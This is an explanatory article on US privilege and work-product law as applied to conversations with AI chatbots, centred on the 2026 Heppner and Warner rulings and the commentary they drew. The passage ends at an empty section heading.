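# Heppner, Warner and legal privilege for conversations with AI chatbots

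## Attorney-client privilege, work product and waiver in US courts

Two protections usually let people preparing a legal case in the United States keep part of that preparation from the other side. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to obtain or give legal advice. Work product protection ordinarily prevents an opponent from obtaining material prepared in anticipation of litigation. In 2026, US courts began to decide how far either protection extends when a person prepares using an AI chatbot.

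On February 10, 2026, two federal judges reached different results on whether people in court cases could keep their AI chatbot conversations from the other side. In New York, Jed Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, allowed prosecutors to use a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In Michigan, Anthony Patti (2026), in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.*, allowed a woman suing her former employer without a lawyer to withhold her ChatGPT materials. Both judges applied existing law rather than writing new rules for AI. American lawyers have argued over that law since at least the 1940s, and the two rulings are hard to compare without understanding it.

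That law matters because each side in an American civil lawsuit can demand documents and testimony from the other, in a stage called discovery. A party must hand over relevant material even when it hurts that party's case. In *Hickman v. Taylor*, Justice Frank Murphy (1947) wrote for the Supreme Court that proper litigation requires both sides to know all the relevant facts that either has gathered. A party that withholds a document normally has to list it in a privilege log, which names the protection for each item. A party can also waive a protection, meaning it loses the protection through its own conduct, usually by showing the material to someone else.

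### The three elements of attorney-client privilege

Rakoff took his test for attorney-client privilege from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes New York. Under that test, a communication is privileged only if it was between a client and his or her attorney, was intended to be and was in fact kept confidential, and was made to obtain or provide legal advice.

Attorney-client privilege exists because lawyers need the full story to give good advice, and clients are more likely to disclose unflattering facts if they trust that their lawyers will keep them confidential. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this reasoning in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), in which the Internal Revenue Service sought managers' answers to a questionnaire that a drug company's lawyers had prepared about suspicious payments to foreign officials. The justices held that the agency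 could not have the answers, because employees had written them in confidence so that the company's lawyers could advise the company. The justices added that the privilege protects what a client tells a lawyer but not the underlying facts. Tax agents could therefore still ask the managers about the payments, and they had already interviewed some 25 of the employees.

Judges nonetheless read the privilege narrowly, because it can require a court to decide a case without evidence that is both true and important. Rakoff described it as an exception to the principle that all relevant proof is essential. The person who claims the privilege has to show that the necessary relationship existed. An unprotected document, such as an old invoice, does not become protected when someone later gives it to a lawyer.

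In *Upjohn*, however, the U.S. Supreme Court warned that an uncertain privilege "is little better than no privilege at all", because people speak frankly only when they can predict what will stay private.

### Kovel and the accountant

Read literally, the first element would exclude everyone in a law office who is not a lawyer. Judge Henry Friendly addressed this problem in the tax case *United States v. Kovel* (1961). Kovel was a former Internal Revenue agent with accounting skills who worked for a law firm that specialized in tax. A grand jury investigating Hopps, one of the firm's clients, wanted to know what Hopps had told Kovel, but Kovel refused to answer. The trial judge took the view that a non-lawyer had no privilege at all and sentenced Kovel to a year in prison for contempt.

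Friendly compared the accountant to an interpreter. A client who speaks only a foreign language does not lose the privilege because an interpreter sits in the room, or because the lawyer sends the client to the interpreter first and then receives a summary. "Accounting concepts are a foreign language to some lawyers in almost all cases," he wrote. The privilege therefore also survives when an accountant helps the lawyer understand a complicated tax story.

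The privilege covers what a client tells an accountant only if he says it in confidence to get legal advice from the lawyer. If he wants only accounting work, or the accountant's own advice, there is no privilege. A client whose lawyer sends him to an accountant can claim the privilege for what he tells the accountant, but a client who goes to his own accountant first cannot, even if he later consults a lawyer about the same matter. Friendly conceded that some readers would find the line rather arbitrary, but thought it unavoidable if lawyers were to have outside help and accountants were to have no privilege of their own. Because nobody had established how Hopps came to be talking to Kovel, the appeals court vacated the sentence and returned the case to the trial judge to find out.

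In a Kovel arrangement, a lawyer uses a non-lawyer expert as an agent so that the expert's communications fall within the attorney-client privilege. Courts have read Kovel narrowly. In *United States v. Ackert* (FindLaw), the Second Circuit later described it as covering an accountant whose role is to clarify communications between attorney and client. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes that the only helpers on the client's own side who usually fall within the privilege are translators and interpreters.

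### Work product, from a sunken tugboat to Rule 26(b)(3)

Attorney-client privilege did not protect the material a lawyer had gathered from witnesses in *Hickman v. Taylor*. The tug *J.M. Taylor* sank in the Delaware River in February 1943, and five of its nine crew members drowned. Three days later the owners and their insurers hired a law firm. One of its lawyers, Fortenbaugh, took signed statements from the four survivors and wrote memoranda of his conversations with some other people. A claimant for one of the dead men then sued and demanded exact copies of the written statements and the details of the oral ones. When the owners and Fortenbaugh refused, the trial court held them in contempt and ordered them imprisoned until they complied.

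The privilege did not apply, because it does not cover what a lawyer learns from a witness, but the Supreme Court still sided with Fortenbaugh. Murphy reasoned that lawyers have to sift facts, form theories and plan strategy, and cannot do so properly if the opponent can read their work. If the other side could demand such papers, "much of what is now put down in writing would remain unwritten." The claimant had also lost very little, because the survivors had already testified at a public hearing and he could talk to them himself.

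Murphy allowed exceptions to the protection. A party that needs facts hidden in the other lawyer's file, or whose witnesses have died or moved out of reach, can ask a court to order production, but must give adequate reasons. He thought no showing of need in this case could justify making the lawyer disclose his own recollections of what witnesses told him.

*Hickman* concerned papers that a lawyer had made or collected, so it left open what happens when an investigator, an insurer's claims agent or the party himself does the work. Lower courts disagreed on this for more than twenty years, until Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(3) settled it for federal civil suits in 1970. The rule, as printed in the U.S. Code (2011), ordinarily protects from discovery any document or object made for a current or expected lawsuit "by or for another party or its representative". Representatives include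 attorneys, consultants, insurers and agents. In their note to the rule, the drafters explained that they meant to protect what a party prepares as well as attorneys' work. McGuireWoods' *Party's “Representative” Can Create Protected Work Product* (2025) points out that some lawyers still do not realize this.

The rule has an exception for a party that has substantial need of the material to prepare its case and cannot get the substantial equivalent by other means without undue hardship. The drafters had witness statements in mind. A witness may have given one side an account just after an accident and then forgotten it, may refuse to talk to the other side, or may now be telling a different story. The rule does not cover papers that a business produces in the ordinary course of its work. Here too, the facts remain discoverable even when the document that records them is not.

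Opinion work product, which shows mental impressions, legal theories or strategy, gets more protection than collected facts. A judge who finds substantial need and orders production must still prevent disclosure of such thinking, if necessary by redacting the document. In *Upjohn*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government needs "a far stronger showing" than the ordinary showing of need to obtain a lawyer's notes of what witnesses told him. The Court did not decide whether any showing could be strong enough.

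The first part of the rule covers documents that a party prepares, but the sentence on mental impressions covers only those of "a party's attorney or other representative". This small difference in wording matters most for pro se litigants, people who conduct a case without a lawyer. The drafters were more generous in their note in the U.S. Code, where they wrote that a party may have to reveal some opinions and contentions in answer to formal questions but is entitled to withhold internal documents that contain them.

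Courts also use a second description of work product, which centers on the attorney. The U.S. Supreme Court in *United States v. Nobles* (1975) placed the attorney's mental processes at the core of the doctrine, and the Second Circuit has spoken of materials prepared "by or at the behest of counsel". A memorandum that a client writes without a request from counsel easily fits the text of Rule 26(b)(3) but may not qualify under the Second Circuit's phrase. Much of the disagreement about chatbots depends on which description a judge starts from.

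### Two rules of waiver

Patti distinguished the waiver rule for attorney-client privilege from the one for work product. Voluntary disclosure to a third person generally waives the privilege, but the holder loses work-product protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way that is likely to put it in an adversary's hands. He relied on federal appeals court decisions from the District of Columbia Circuit in 1980 and the Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, in 2002.

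The difference follows from the purpose of each protection. The privilege depends on confidentiality between client and lawyer, and a client who tells a neighbor the same thing shows that it was not really confidential. Interpreters and Kovel accountants are exceptions because the lawyer needs them to give advice. Work product protection exists to stop one side from benefiting from the other side's preparation. Showing a draft argument to a neighbor does not help the opponent unless the neighbor passes it on.

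A litigant can also waive work product protection by using the material as evidence. In *Nobles*, a bank robbery case, a defense investigator interviewed two eyewitnesses and wrote a report. The defense wanted him to testify that the witnesses had been much less sure when he spoke to them, but would not show prosecutors the relevant parts of the report. The U.S. Supreme Court held that by calling the investigator as a witness, the defendant had waived protection for the subjects of his testimony. Ordinary use of notes in court, such as to prepare questions, normally does not waive protection.

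### A client's handwritten notes

Suppose a builder expects a customer to sue him over a cracked foundation. Before his first meeting with a lawyer, he writes three pages by hand. They give the dates of the work, the depth of the trench, and his private opinion that the drainage complaint is the one to worry about.

If the builder gives the pages to his lawyer and shows them to nobody else, he has a good claim to attorney-client privilege. The customer's lawyer can still ask him under oath how deep the trench was, and he has to answer. In a civil suit the pages are also work product, because a party prepared them in anticipation of litigation. A judge who protects only work that counsel did or requested might disagree, since the builder wrote the pages before he had met any lawyer.

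Suppose the builder had first shown the pages to his brother-in-law for his opinion. He would probably have lost the privilege. He would still have work product protection, because the brother-in-law has no connection with the customer, but that protection is weaker than the privilege. If concrete now fills the trench and nobody else measured it, the customer may be able to show substantial need for the builder's measurement, and a judge could order him to hand over the pages with the remark about drainage blacked out. If he had sent the pages to the customer in the hope of a settlement, he would have lost both protections.

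### Criminal cases

Rule 26(b)(3) is a civil rule. Rule 16 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure governs pretrial discovery in federal prosecutions, and it gives the government much less than a civil opponent would get. Prosecutors may ask to inspect a defendant's documents only after the defendant has requested documents from them and they have complied. Even then, they may see only items that the defendant intends to use in presenting his own case at trial. Rule 16(b)(2)(A) also exempts reports, memoranda and other documents, except scientific and medical reports, that the defendant, the defendant's lawyer or an agent made during the investigation or defense of the case. This exemption has no exception for substantial need.

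The exemption therefore protects a criminal defendant better than a party to a civil suit, but only against demands that prosecutors make under Rule 16. Prosecutors can also get papers through search warrants and grand jury subpoenas, among other means. If the government obtains a defendant's notes in one of those ways, the defendant has to rely on the doctrine that judges developed from *Hickman*. The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *Nobles* that this doctrine applies in criminal cases, where it considered the doctrine's role "even more vital" than in civil ones. Because this version of work product centers on the attorney's thinking, criminal defendants, who have the most to lose, may have to rely on a less helpful rule than civil parties do.

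### Which rulings bind other courts

Federal trial courts are called district courts, and one district judge's decision does not bind any other judge, even in the same district. District judges must follow the Supreme Court and the court of appeals for their circuit. New York is in the Second Circuit and Michigan is in the Sixth, so Rakoff and Patti had to follow different appeals courts. Rakoff knew of no earlier case on privilege and AI platforms, so he had no higher court's ruling on that precise question to follow.

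Patti is a magistrate judge. Magistrate judges rank below district judges and decide matters such as discovery disputes, subject to a district judge's review. At the end of his order, Patti reminded both sides that they had 14 days to file objections with the district judge, who can set aside a magistrate judge's discovery order if it is clearly erroneous or contrary to law. Rakoff declined to follow a 2021 work product ruling by a magistrate judge in his own district, observing that it did not bind him. Other judges follow rulings at this level only if they find the reasoning persuasive, so two judges can read the same rule differently for years before an appeals court decides the question.

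### What a chatbot provider keeps

The builder had the only copy of his pages and decided who saw them. A chatbot user's prompt, the text he enters, goes to the provider's computers, which return an output. The provider commonly keeps a record of both, and what it may do with that record depends largely on the contract.

Users of a consumer tool accept its public terms when they sign up. These terms commonly allow the provider to train its models on conversations and, in some circumstances, to disclose them to others. The February 2025 Anthropic policy that Rakoff examined allowed both. An enterprise tool is governed by a business contract, which usually restricts training on the customer's data and disclosure of it. Court orders already reflect this difference. *A Tool-Based Framework* (2026), an article by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes a Colorado order that lets litigants put confidential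 case material into an AI tool only if the provider's contract forbids both training on the material and disclosing it. The court expected most mainstream tools to fail this condition.

Such terms are relevant to attorney-client privilege because they affect whether a user could reasonably expect the provider to keep a conversation confidential. Waiver of work-product protection depends on whether the opponent is likely to obtain the record, and a provider does not give the opponent a conversation by training on it or storing it on a server.

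## United States v. Heppner: why exchanges with Claude were not privileged

Bradley Heppner was chairman of GWG Holdings, a publicly traded company that went bankrupt in 2022. It left thousands of small investors with bonds that Kelly (2026) describes as worthless in *GWG’s Heppner hires Puff Daddy’s attorneys as criminal sentencing looms*. Prosecutors in New York accused him of defrauding GWG's investors of more than $150 million through false statements and undisclosed deals involving two private companies he controlled. A grand jury indicted him on October 28, 2025, for securities fraud, wire fraud and related offenses. He pleaded not guilty.

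Before the indictment, Heppner received a grand jury subpoena, and discussions with the government made it clear that he was the target of the investigation. Sometime after that, in 2025, he began using Claude, which none of his lawyers had suggested. According to the lawyers, whose account Rakoff relied on, he produced reports outlining a defense strategy and the factual and legal arguments he might make against the expected charges.

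FBI agents arrested Heppner in Texas on November 4, 2025 (the date is from the U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *U.S. v. Heppner, 25 Cr. 503*). They also searched his home under a warrant and seized documents and electronic devices. His lawyers then told the government that about 31 of the seized documents recorded exchanges with Claude. They claimed privilege on the grounds that Heppner had typed in information he had learned from his lawyers, had made the documents in order to talk to them and get legal advice, and had later shared the contents with them. Their privilege log described the documents as AI-generated analysis that conveyed facts to counsel for the purpose of obtaining legal advice. The two sides agreed that the government would set the documents aside unread until the judge ruled.

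Prosecutors asked for that ruling on February 6, 2026. Rakoff heard argument four days later and granted their motion from the bench, then gave his reasons in a 12-page memorandum on February 17. He limited the question to people who use a public AI platform to deal with a criminal investigation that is already under way.

A Manhattan jury convicted Heppner on four charges in May. Kelly reports that in October Rakoff allowed him to replace his lawyers from the firm Quinn Emanuel, and that the court postponed his sentencing without setting a new date. Heppner reportedly plans to appeal. The Second Circuit would hear the appeal and could rule on the privilege question if his new lawyers raise it.

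### Two common errors about the case

Rakoff's memorandum indicates that Heppner already had lawyers when he used Claude to do some of the preparation on his own. They told the judge that the documents contained information they had given him "over the course of our representation", so they must already have been representing him when he created the documents. Some accounts say he had not yet retained a defense lawyer. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel*, for example, includes this among the prosecutors' arguments.

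Rakoff's ruling allowed prosecutors to read documents they already had, so it is also an error to say that he ordered Heppner to hand them over. Steptoe's *Public AI Use Not Privileged* describes the ruling as meaning that the documents "must be disclosed to the government", although it goes on to note that the government already had them.

Privilege does not prevent a seizure under a valid warrant, but it can limit what investigators may read afterwards. In *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, the law professors Roth and Wexler (2026) cite a later case in the same district, *United States v. Kim*, in which prosecutors served a warrant on OpenAI for a defendant's ChatGPT prompts. The defendant objected that the prompts were privileged, and in June 2026 the court rejected his challenge to the warrant.

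### Claude is not an attorney

Rakoff found that Heppner's documents lacked "at least two, if not all three" of the elements in the Second Circuit's test for privilege. The first element is a communication between a client and an attorney. Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not an attorney and that a discussion of legal issues between two non-attorneys is not privileged. In his view, that alone was enough to reject the claim.

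Nobody disputes that Claude is not an attorney, but that may not be enough to decide the case, because under *Kovel* the privilege can cover what a client tells a non-lawyer whose help the lawyer needs. Roth and Wexler argue that courts should have applied the same test to Claude by asking whether the exchange was necessary for Heppner to get legal services from his lawyers. They add that the client may choose the helper, just as the foreign client in Friendly's example could bring his own interpreter. In 2020 the Second Circuit upheld privilege for communications that included a consulting firm the client had retained, because the firm was essential to interpreting large amounts of data.

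The necessity test is demanding. The First Circuit, the appeals court for most of New England, requires the outsider's involvement to be nearly indispensable or to serve some specialized purpose, not merely to be convenient. In *Ackert*, the Second Circuit refused to extend the privilege to conversations with an investment banker even if they had significantly helped the lawyer give advice.

Heppner would have struggled to pass a test of necessity. His lawyers could have asked him for the facts and analyzed the law themselves. Above the Law's *AI Research Can Be Used Against Clients in Court. It Shouldn't Be* (2026) puts their rates at more than $3,000 an hour and asks why he should not have tried to save money. Saving money is a sensible reason to use Claude, but it looks more like convenience than necessity. Roth and Wexler concede that the right test might not have changed the outcome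 for him.

Roth and Wexler's argument is stronger for a defendant whose public defender has hundreds of other clients and no time to research the case. They acknowledge that the leading decisions concern lawyers who lacked expertise in, for example, a foreign language or accounting. They reply that a lawyer with unlimited time could have learned accounting too, so a lack of expertise is partly a lack of time. The reply is clever, but it would greatly widen the exception, since most clients could say their lawyers should have spent more time on the case.

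Rakoff's first step was therefore incomplete, because it left out an exception that he discussed three paragraphs later. But the exception probably would not have protected these documents.

### What Anthropic's privacy policy allowed

On the second element, confidentiality, Rakoff relied on Anthropic's privacy policy dated February 19, 2025, as well as the fact that Heppner had communicated with an outside company. As he read the policy, Anthropic collects users' inputs and Claude's outputs, uses them to train Claude, and reserves the right to disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. He concluded that a user who had agreed to those terms could not reasonably expect confidentiality.

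Rakoff's point about training does not match the document he cited. In the February version of its *Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train its models on inputs or outputs unless the conversation was flagged for safety review, the user reported the material to Anthropic (for instance, through a feedback button), or the user had explicitly opted in. Elsewhere, the policy lists data "that our users or crowd workers provide" among Anthropic's training sources, and someone who read only that passage could easily come away with Rakoff's impression.

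On August 28, 2025, Anthropic announced that it would change that default and train on consumer chats unless the user opted out, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025). Existing users had until September 28 to choose. If they accepted, Anthropic could train on their new chats and any old ones they resumed. A later version of the clause, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*, still permits training on flagged or reported conversations after a user has opted out.

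Rakoff's description of training thus fits the later terms better than the ones he cited. The terms that applied to Heppner depend on when he used Claude and which setting he chose. The memorandum dates the chats only to 2025, after the subpoena. Anthropic would not normally have trained on chats from July, when the February policy applied, but it may well have trained on chats from October.

Rakoff's argument about disclosure was stronger. Under the February policy, Anthropic could give personal data to regulators "as required by law", in response to their requests or to assist in investigations. It could also disclose data to third parties in connection with claims, disputes or litigation. Rakoff read this as notice that Anthropic might disclose a conversation even without a subpoena. The wording supports him, since several of the grounds do not depend on legal compulsion. He also cited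 a January 2026 order in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, in which another court in his district found that users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations they voluntarily disclosed to an AI platform that retains them in the normal course of business.

Users did keep some control, since deleting a conversation removed it from their history immediately and from Anthropic's own systems within 30 days. The policy did not cover people who used Claude through an employer's business account, where the employer's contract governs the data. Rakoff's reasoning on confidentiality therefore does not automatically extend to enterprise tools.

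### The comparison with email and cloud storage

Without the training point, Rakoff's finding rests mainly on a company having stored the conversations and reserved a right to disclose them. Many email and cloud storage providers do the same, and clients routinely email their lawyers without losing the privilege.

Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of the Michigan Supreme Court, and Shlomo Klapper, who founded a company that makes an AI platform for courts, based their criticism of the ruling on this comparison. The *Sedona Conference Journal* published their criticism in April, according to eDiscovery Today's *Machine Isn't the Interlocutor* (2026). Langan, Herrera and Nugent (2026) describe the argument in some detail in *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* before disagreeing with it.

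McCormack and Klapper want courts to ask whether the information was privileged and, if so, whether entering it into a piece of technology waived the privilege. Telling another person a secret is risky because that person may testify about it, may have to produce a record of it, or may choose to pass it on. In their view, none of this applies to Claude, which cannot testify or decide to betray a confidence. They cite a 2017 American Bar Association ethics opinion for the view that a provider's technical ability to access data is not disclosure. They also argue that Microsoft and Google reserve functionally identical rights to process customers' content to improve their products.

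Langan is a law clerk to a federal judge in northern New York, and Herrera and Nugent were summer interns in the same chambers, writing in their own names. They accept that Anthropic's terms resemble those of cloud providers, but they see a difference in training. Researchers have extracted passages of training data from language models, including substantial portions of copyrighted books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so an unusual sentence in one user's prompt might appear in another user's output. They point out that McCormack and Klapper do not address whether product improvement at Microsoft or Google carries a similar risk.

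Langan and colleagues describe the risk as theoretical and possibly very small. For Heppner it was probably smaller still. The policy they quote dates from January 2026, after FBI agents had seized his documents. Under the terms that Rakoff cited, Anthropic would not ordinarily have trained on his chats. The researchers they cite also had most success with text that was distinctive or appeared repeatedly in the training data. A private conversation may be distinctive, but it is unlikely to appear many times.

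As Roth and Wexler describe the law, a client has to take reasonable steps to keep a communication confidential, but perfect secrecy is not required. Someone who confides in an impostor keeps the privilege if he reasonably believed the impostor was a lawyer. They do not think clients must check whether their homes are bugged or study the technical fine print of an online service.

Rakoff responded only briefly to the cloud comparison, writing that the use of a cloud-based word processor is not intrinsically privileged either. That is correct, and his critics accept it, but it does not answer their argument that a letter to a lawyer keeps any privilege it would otherwise have when it is typed in a cloud document. Confidentiality is the weakest part of the ruling, partly because Rakoff misdescribed the policy and partly because his reasoning, taken literally, would threaten many drafts and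 notes whose protection nobody has ever questioned.

### Tool or interlocutor

Even if a chatbot is as confidential as email, it differs from email because it answers the user. Much of the debate over *Heppner* is about how much this difference matters.

In May 2026, while still representing Heppner, Quinn Emanuel published an article that treats AI as a tool and argues that protection depends on the legal mind using it. The article counts *Heppner* among the decisions that support this view, which is a generous reading. Rakoff thought that comparing Claude to other software only weakened the claim of privilege, and in a footnote he treated Claude and Anthropic as third parties like any other.

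The tool theory would have helped Heppner more than the article suggests. If Claude was only a tool, the thinking in the reports was Heppner's alone, and he was preparing to talk to his lawyers. That makes the reports much like the notes a client writes before meeting a lawyer. Quinn Emanuel attributes his loss to the lack of direction from counsel, but clients do not need a lawyer's instruction to write such notes.

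Langan and colleagues take the opposite view, that a chatbot functions as an interlocutor, or partner in a conversation. Unlike a notepad, it produces new responses that resemble a person's, and some of them are false. A system with memory across sessions can also reproduce what a user told it earlier. Langan and colleagues quote a dictionary that defines an interlocutor as a person, but they argue that relying on this definition assumes the conclusion, because McCormack and Klapper themselves asked courts to look at function.

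Roth and Wexler place chatbots between Google Docs and a human expert. People use chatbots to record their thoughts, but also to get expertise they lack, as they would from a consultant. If every confidential question to a chatbot were privileged, a client could ask one anything about his case in near-absolute secrecy, while the same question to an accountant would have to pass the necessity test. They suggest that a court might require something less than necessity from a chatbot user, but they do not specify what.

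The prompts and the outputs may deserve different treatment. A prompt describing what had happened at GWG, written by Heppner for his lawyers' benefit, would be hard to distinguish from notes. Claude's analysis of his possible defenses is more like a memorandum from a consultant no one had hired. Rakoff treated the 31 documents as a single category, so it is unclear from his ruling whether this distinction would have mattered to him.

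Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, conclude that a defendant who used an AI translator would lose the privilege under the ruling. Suppose he speaks only Portuguese and uses Claude to translate his account into English before sending it to his lawyer. *Kovel* would cover a human interpreter who did the same work, even one the client had found himself. But an AI translator is not an attorney, it runs on a company's servers under similar terms, and no lawyer told the client to use it. *Heppner* did not involve translation, and a later judge could say that a translator only carries the client's message to the lawyer. To reach that conclusion, the judge would have to look at what the AI did in the exchange, which Rakoff did not do when he held that there was no privilege simply because Claude is not an attorney.

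### Whose legal advice Heppner wanted

Rakoff thought the third element, the purpose of obtaining legal advice, was perhaps a closer call. Heppner's lawyers asserted that he had used Claude for the "express purpose of talking to counsel", but conceded that they had not directed him to do it. Rakoff reasoned from this that Heppner had communicated with Claude of his own volition, so the question was whether he intended to get legal advice from Claude, rather than whether he later shared the outputs with his lawyers.

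The judge relied on an exhibit to decide whether Heppner had sought legal advice from Claude. Prosecutors had asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, and it replied that it was not a lawyer, could not provide formal legal advice, and would recommend a qualified attorney. This is weak evidence of what Heppner wanted. The prosecutors asked Claude a general question for use in their motion, while Heppner had spent his sessions on defense strategy and legal arguments. Help with those is legal advice in the everyday sense, even if Claude says it can't give legal advice.

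The larger difficulty is that Rakoff asked whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude. A client who makes notes before a meeting also acts of his own volition, and he wants advice from his lawyer. Rakoff accepted that confidential notes made with the intent of sharing them with an attorney are different, citing *United States v. DeFonte*, a 2006 Second Circuit decision about such notes. He distinguished Heppner's documents because Heppner had first shared the equivalent of his notes with Claude. That distinction again depends on confidentiality. If Claude did not count as a third party, it would be hard to say that a man who made reports for his lawyers had the wrong purpose.

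Much therefore depends on whether Heppner made the exchanges with Claude for his lawyers. Rakoff had only the defense's account of this, which consisted of counsel's assertion about the purpose and the description in the privilege log. He did not decide whether the assertion was true, because on his view of the law it made no difference. Roth and Wexler suggest that under a different rule the lawyers would have had a reason to build a fuller record, for example with affidavits about how they used the material.

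### What counsel's direction might have changed

Heppner's counsel did not direct him to use Claude. If counsel had, Rakoff wrote, citing *Kovel*, Claude might arguably have functioned in a manner "akin to a highly trained professional" who acts as the lawyer's agent within the privilege. Lawyers have quoted this passage more than any other in the opinion.

The remark is dictum, so Rakoff did not need it to decide the case and it binds nobody. He also hedged it with "might" and "arguably". Still, it rules out the broadest reading of the decision. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) warns that commentators overstate the ruling when they claim that any use of generative AI in a legal matter automatically waives privilege.

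The remark does not obviously fit with the rest of the opinion. If a lawyer had told Heppner to write his reports with Claude, and he had used the same consumer account, Anthropic would have kept the same records and reserved the same rights to disclose them. If those terms destroyed confidentiality when he acted alone, the lawyer's instruction would not restore it. Rakoff did not explain the remark, but he may have had in mind a service with stricter terms, or thought that an agent's access to information does not count as disclosure to an outsider.

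Other writers object to the remark for opposite reasons. In *Against an AI Privilege*, a November 2025 essay that Rakoff relied on elsewhere in his opinion, the law professor Robbins defines an agent as a person who consents to act for someone else, is subject to that person's control and owes fiduciary duties. An AI system can do none of this, so it cannot literally be a Kovel agent. Robbins nonetheless accepts that existing privilege rules apply when AI is used at counsel's direction. Roth and Wexler think Rakoff gave too much weight to counsel's direction, because the necessity test has never depended on whether the lawyer or the client arranged the help.

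On either view, an instruction alone is not enough. A lawyer who tells every client to "use Claude" would still have to explain why he needed its help to advise them. The arrangement would be easier to defend if it involved a particular task, such as organizing 10,000 invoices into a timeline the lawyer had asked for.

### Sharing the reports with the lawyers afterwards

Heppner eventually gave his lawyers the contents of his exchanges with Claude. Relying on *Gould v. Mitsui*, a 1987 Second Circuit decision, Rakoff held that non-privileged communications are not "alchemically changed" into privileged ones when a client shares them with counsel.

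Under settled law, a document that was not privileged when the client made it does not become privileged when he later sends it to a lawyer. Otherwise, a company could protect its most damaging records by sending them all to its lawyers. But a document that a client writes in confidence to get legal advice can be privileged even before he contacts a lawyer.

Rakoff's conclusion here therefore depends entirely on his earlier findings. Emailing the contents to the lawyers may have been protected separately. If Heppner wrote to Quinn Emanuel about which parts of the analysis worried him, that message would be an ordinary confidential communication between client and attorney, and nothing in the opinion suggests otherwise.

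### Footnote 3 and information learned from counsel

At the hearing, Heppner's lawyers also suggested in passing that the documents might be privileged because they included information the lawyers had given him. Rakoff wrote in footnote 3 that even if some of that information was privileged, Heppner waived the privilege by typing it into Claude, just as he would have by telling any other outsider.

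Roth and Wexler point out that Rakoff mainly ruled that the exchanges with Claude were never privileged, so there was no privilege to waive. In discussing attorney-client privilege, he mentions waiver only in the footnote. Much of the commentary, including that of Langan and colleagues, nonetheless describes the whole case as one about waiver.

They illustrate the difference with a client who tells his lawyer that he robbed a bank and writes the same thing in his diary that night. The conversation remains privileged, so prosecutors cannot force the lawyer to describe it. But the diary entry is a separate document. If agents find it in a search, they can use at least the confession, even though the client told his lawyer the same thing in confidence.

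The diary is not a complete answer to footnote 3, because nobody else received it. A client who repeats his lawyer's advice to a friend may lose the privilege for the advice itself, and Rakoff compared Claude to such a friend. Read broadly, footnote 3 could therefore allow an opponent to ask what the lawyers originally told Heppner. Prosecutors had not asked for that. Their motion concerned the seized documents, and Rakoff did not rule on the lawyers' own files or what they had told Heppner in person.

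The comparison with email is strongest for the advice from his lawyers that Heppner put into Claude. For most of what he typed, the dispute is whether privilege arose in the first place, and comparing Claude with a cloud service does not settle that. His lawyers' advice was already privileged, so the only question is whether putting it into Claude counted as disclosing it to an outsider. A client who copies his lawyer's letter into an online document to highlight a paragraph also gives the text to a technology company, and courts generally do not treat this as waiver. Rakoff gave the point one short footnote because the defense had barely argued it. Other judges have more reason to reconsider this part of the opinion than any other. For now, it should also worry clients the most, because it is natural to paste in a lawyer's email to ask what it means.

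### Whether AI conversations should have a privilege of their own

Apart from attorney-client privilege, a new privilege could cover conversations with AI, whether or not a lawyer is involved. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a discussion of "AI privilege" and said that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor.

Robbins wrote his essay to oppose this idea. He argues that recognized privileges protect a trusting human relationship in which the recipient has an enforceable duty of confidentiality. A lawyer owes fiduciary duties and can lose his license, whereas a chatbot provider has terms of service that it can change. Robbins also notes that nobody proposes a privilege for calculators, even though they can do an accountant's arithmetic.

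Rakoff took the requirement of a trusting human relationship from this essay, and Above the Law criticized him for relying on an "ivory tower academic". A better objection is that the requirement does little to decide Heppner's case, because he had a human relationship with licensed lawyers and claimed that the reports served it. Robbins was mainly addressing people who want a privilege without such a relationship, although he also wrote that a client's independent chats with a public chatbot are not privileged "unless integrated into counsel's legal advice".

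Robbins also makes practical objections. People ask chatbots about legal trouble, dinner and their marriages in the same conversation, and courts would have to sort out which parts were privileged. Litigants could pass damaging material through a chatbot to hide it. Providers might gain the most, because a broad privilege could keep regulators from seeing how their systems behave. There is also no evidence that people need a privilege before they will confide in AI. Hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots every week without any assurance of confidentiality. When the U.S. Supreme Court recognized a privilege for psychotherapy in *Jaffee v. Redmond*, by contrast, it could point to near-uniform state law and a clinical consensus that treatment depends on confidentiality.

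The best case for a privilege is about people who have nobody else to ask. Robbins himself offers a version of it, saying that protection could encourage people to be candid and to seek help when cost or shame keeps them away from a professional. Roth and Wexler describe a serious shortage of lawyers. Public defenders in San Francisco have risked jail for contempt rather than take on more cases. Civil litigants have no general right to a lawyer, and a criminal defendant has no constitutional right to an appointed one unless the court actually sentences him to jail. A poor defendant who asks a chatbot about the weakest points in his case may be creating evidence for the other side, a risk that a wealthy defendant can avoid by discussing them in private with his legal team.

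Robbins replies that this calls for better services and privacy statutes. Legislatures could limit how long providers keep sensitive conversations, bar providers from training on them unless users opt in, and give courts a narrow, supervised way to obtain them in serious cases. These rules would usefully protect users from the provider, but they would not have helped Heppner, whose documents came from his home. They would not help much in a civil suit either, because the opponent usually requests the chats from the user, not the company.

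Supporters of a new privilege for chatbot conversations have to explain what it would not cover. Roth and Wexler think prosecutors should undoubtedly still have access to ChatGPT prompts in which a suspect in recent Florida shootings asked how to conceal the crime. Attorney-client privilege already has an exception for communications that further a crime or fraud, and a new privilege could include the same exception. Federal judges can recognize new privileges, but Roth and Wexler would rather they first apply the existing ones properly.

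Existing law gives conversations with chatbots only limited protection. For example, a tenant might ask a chatbot whether she may withhold rent because her heating has failed. She has no lawyer, so attorney-client privilege does not cover the exchange, and if a lawsuit is only a remote possibility, she has no work product protection either. If the landlord sues her a year later, he can ask for the conversation, and only a new privilege would let her refuse.

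## United States v. Heppner: why the defendant's own reports were not work product

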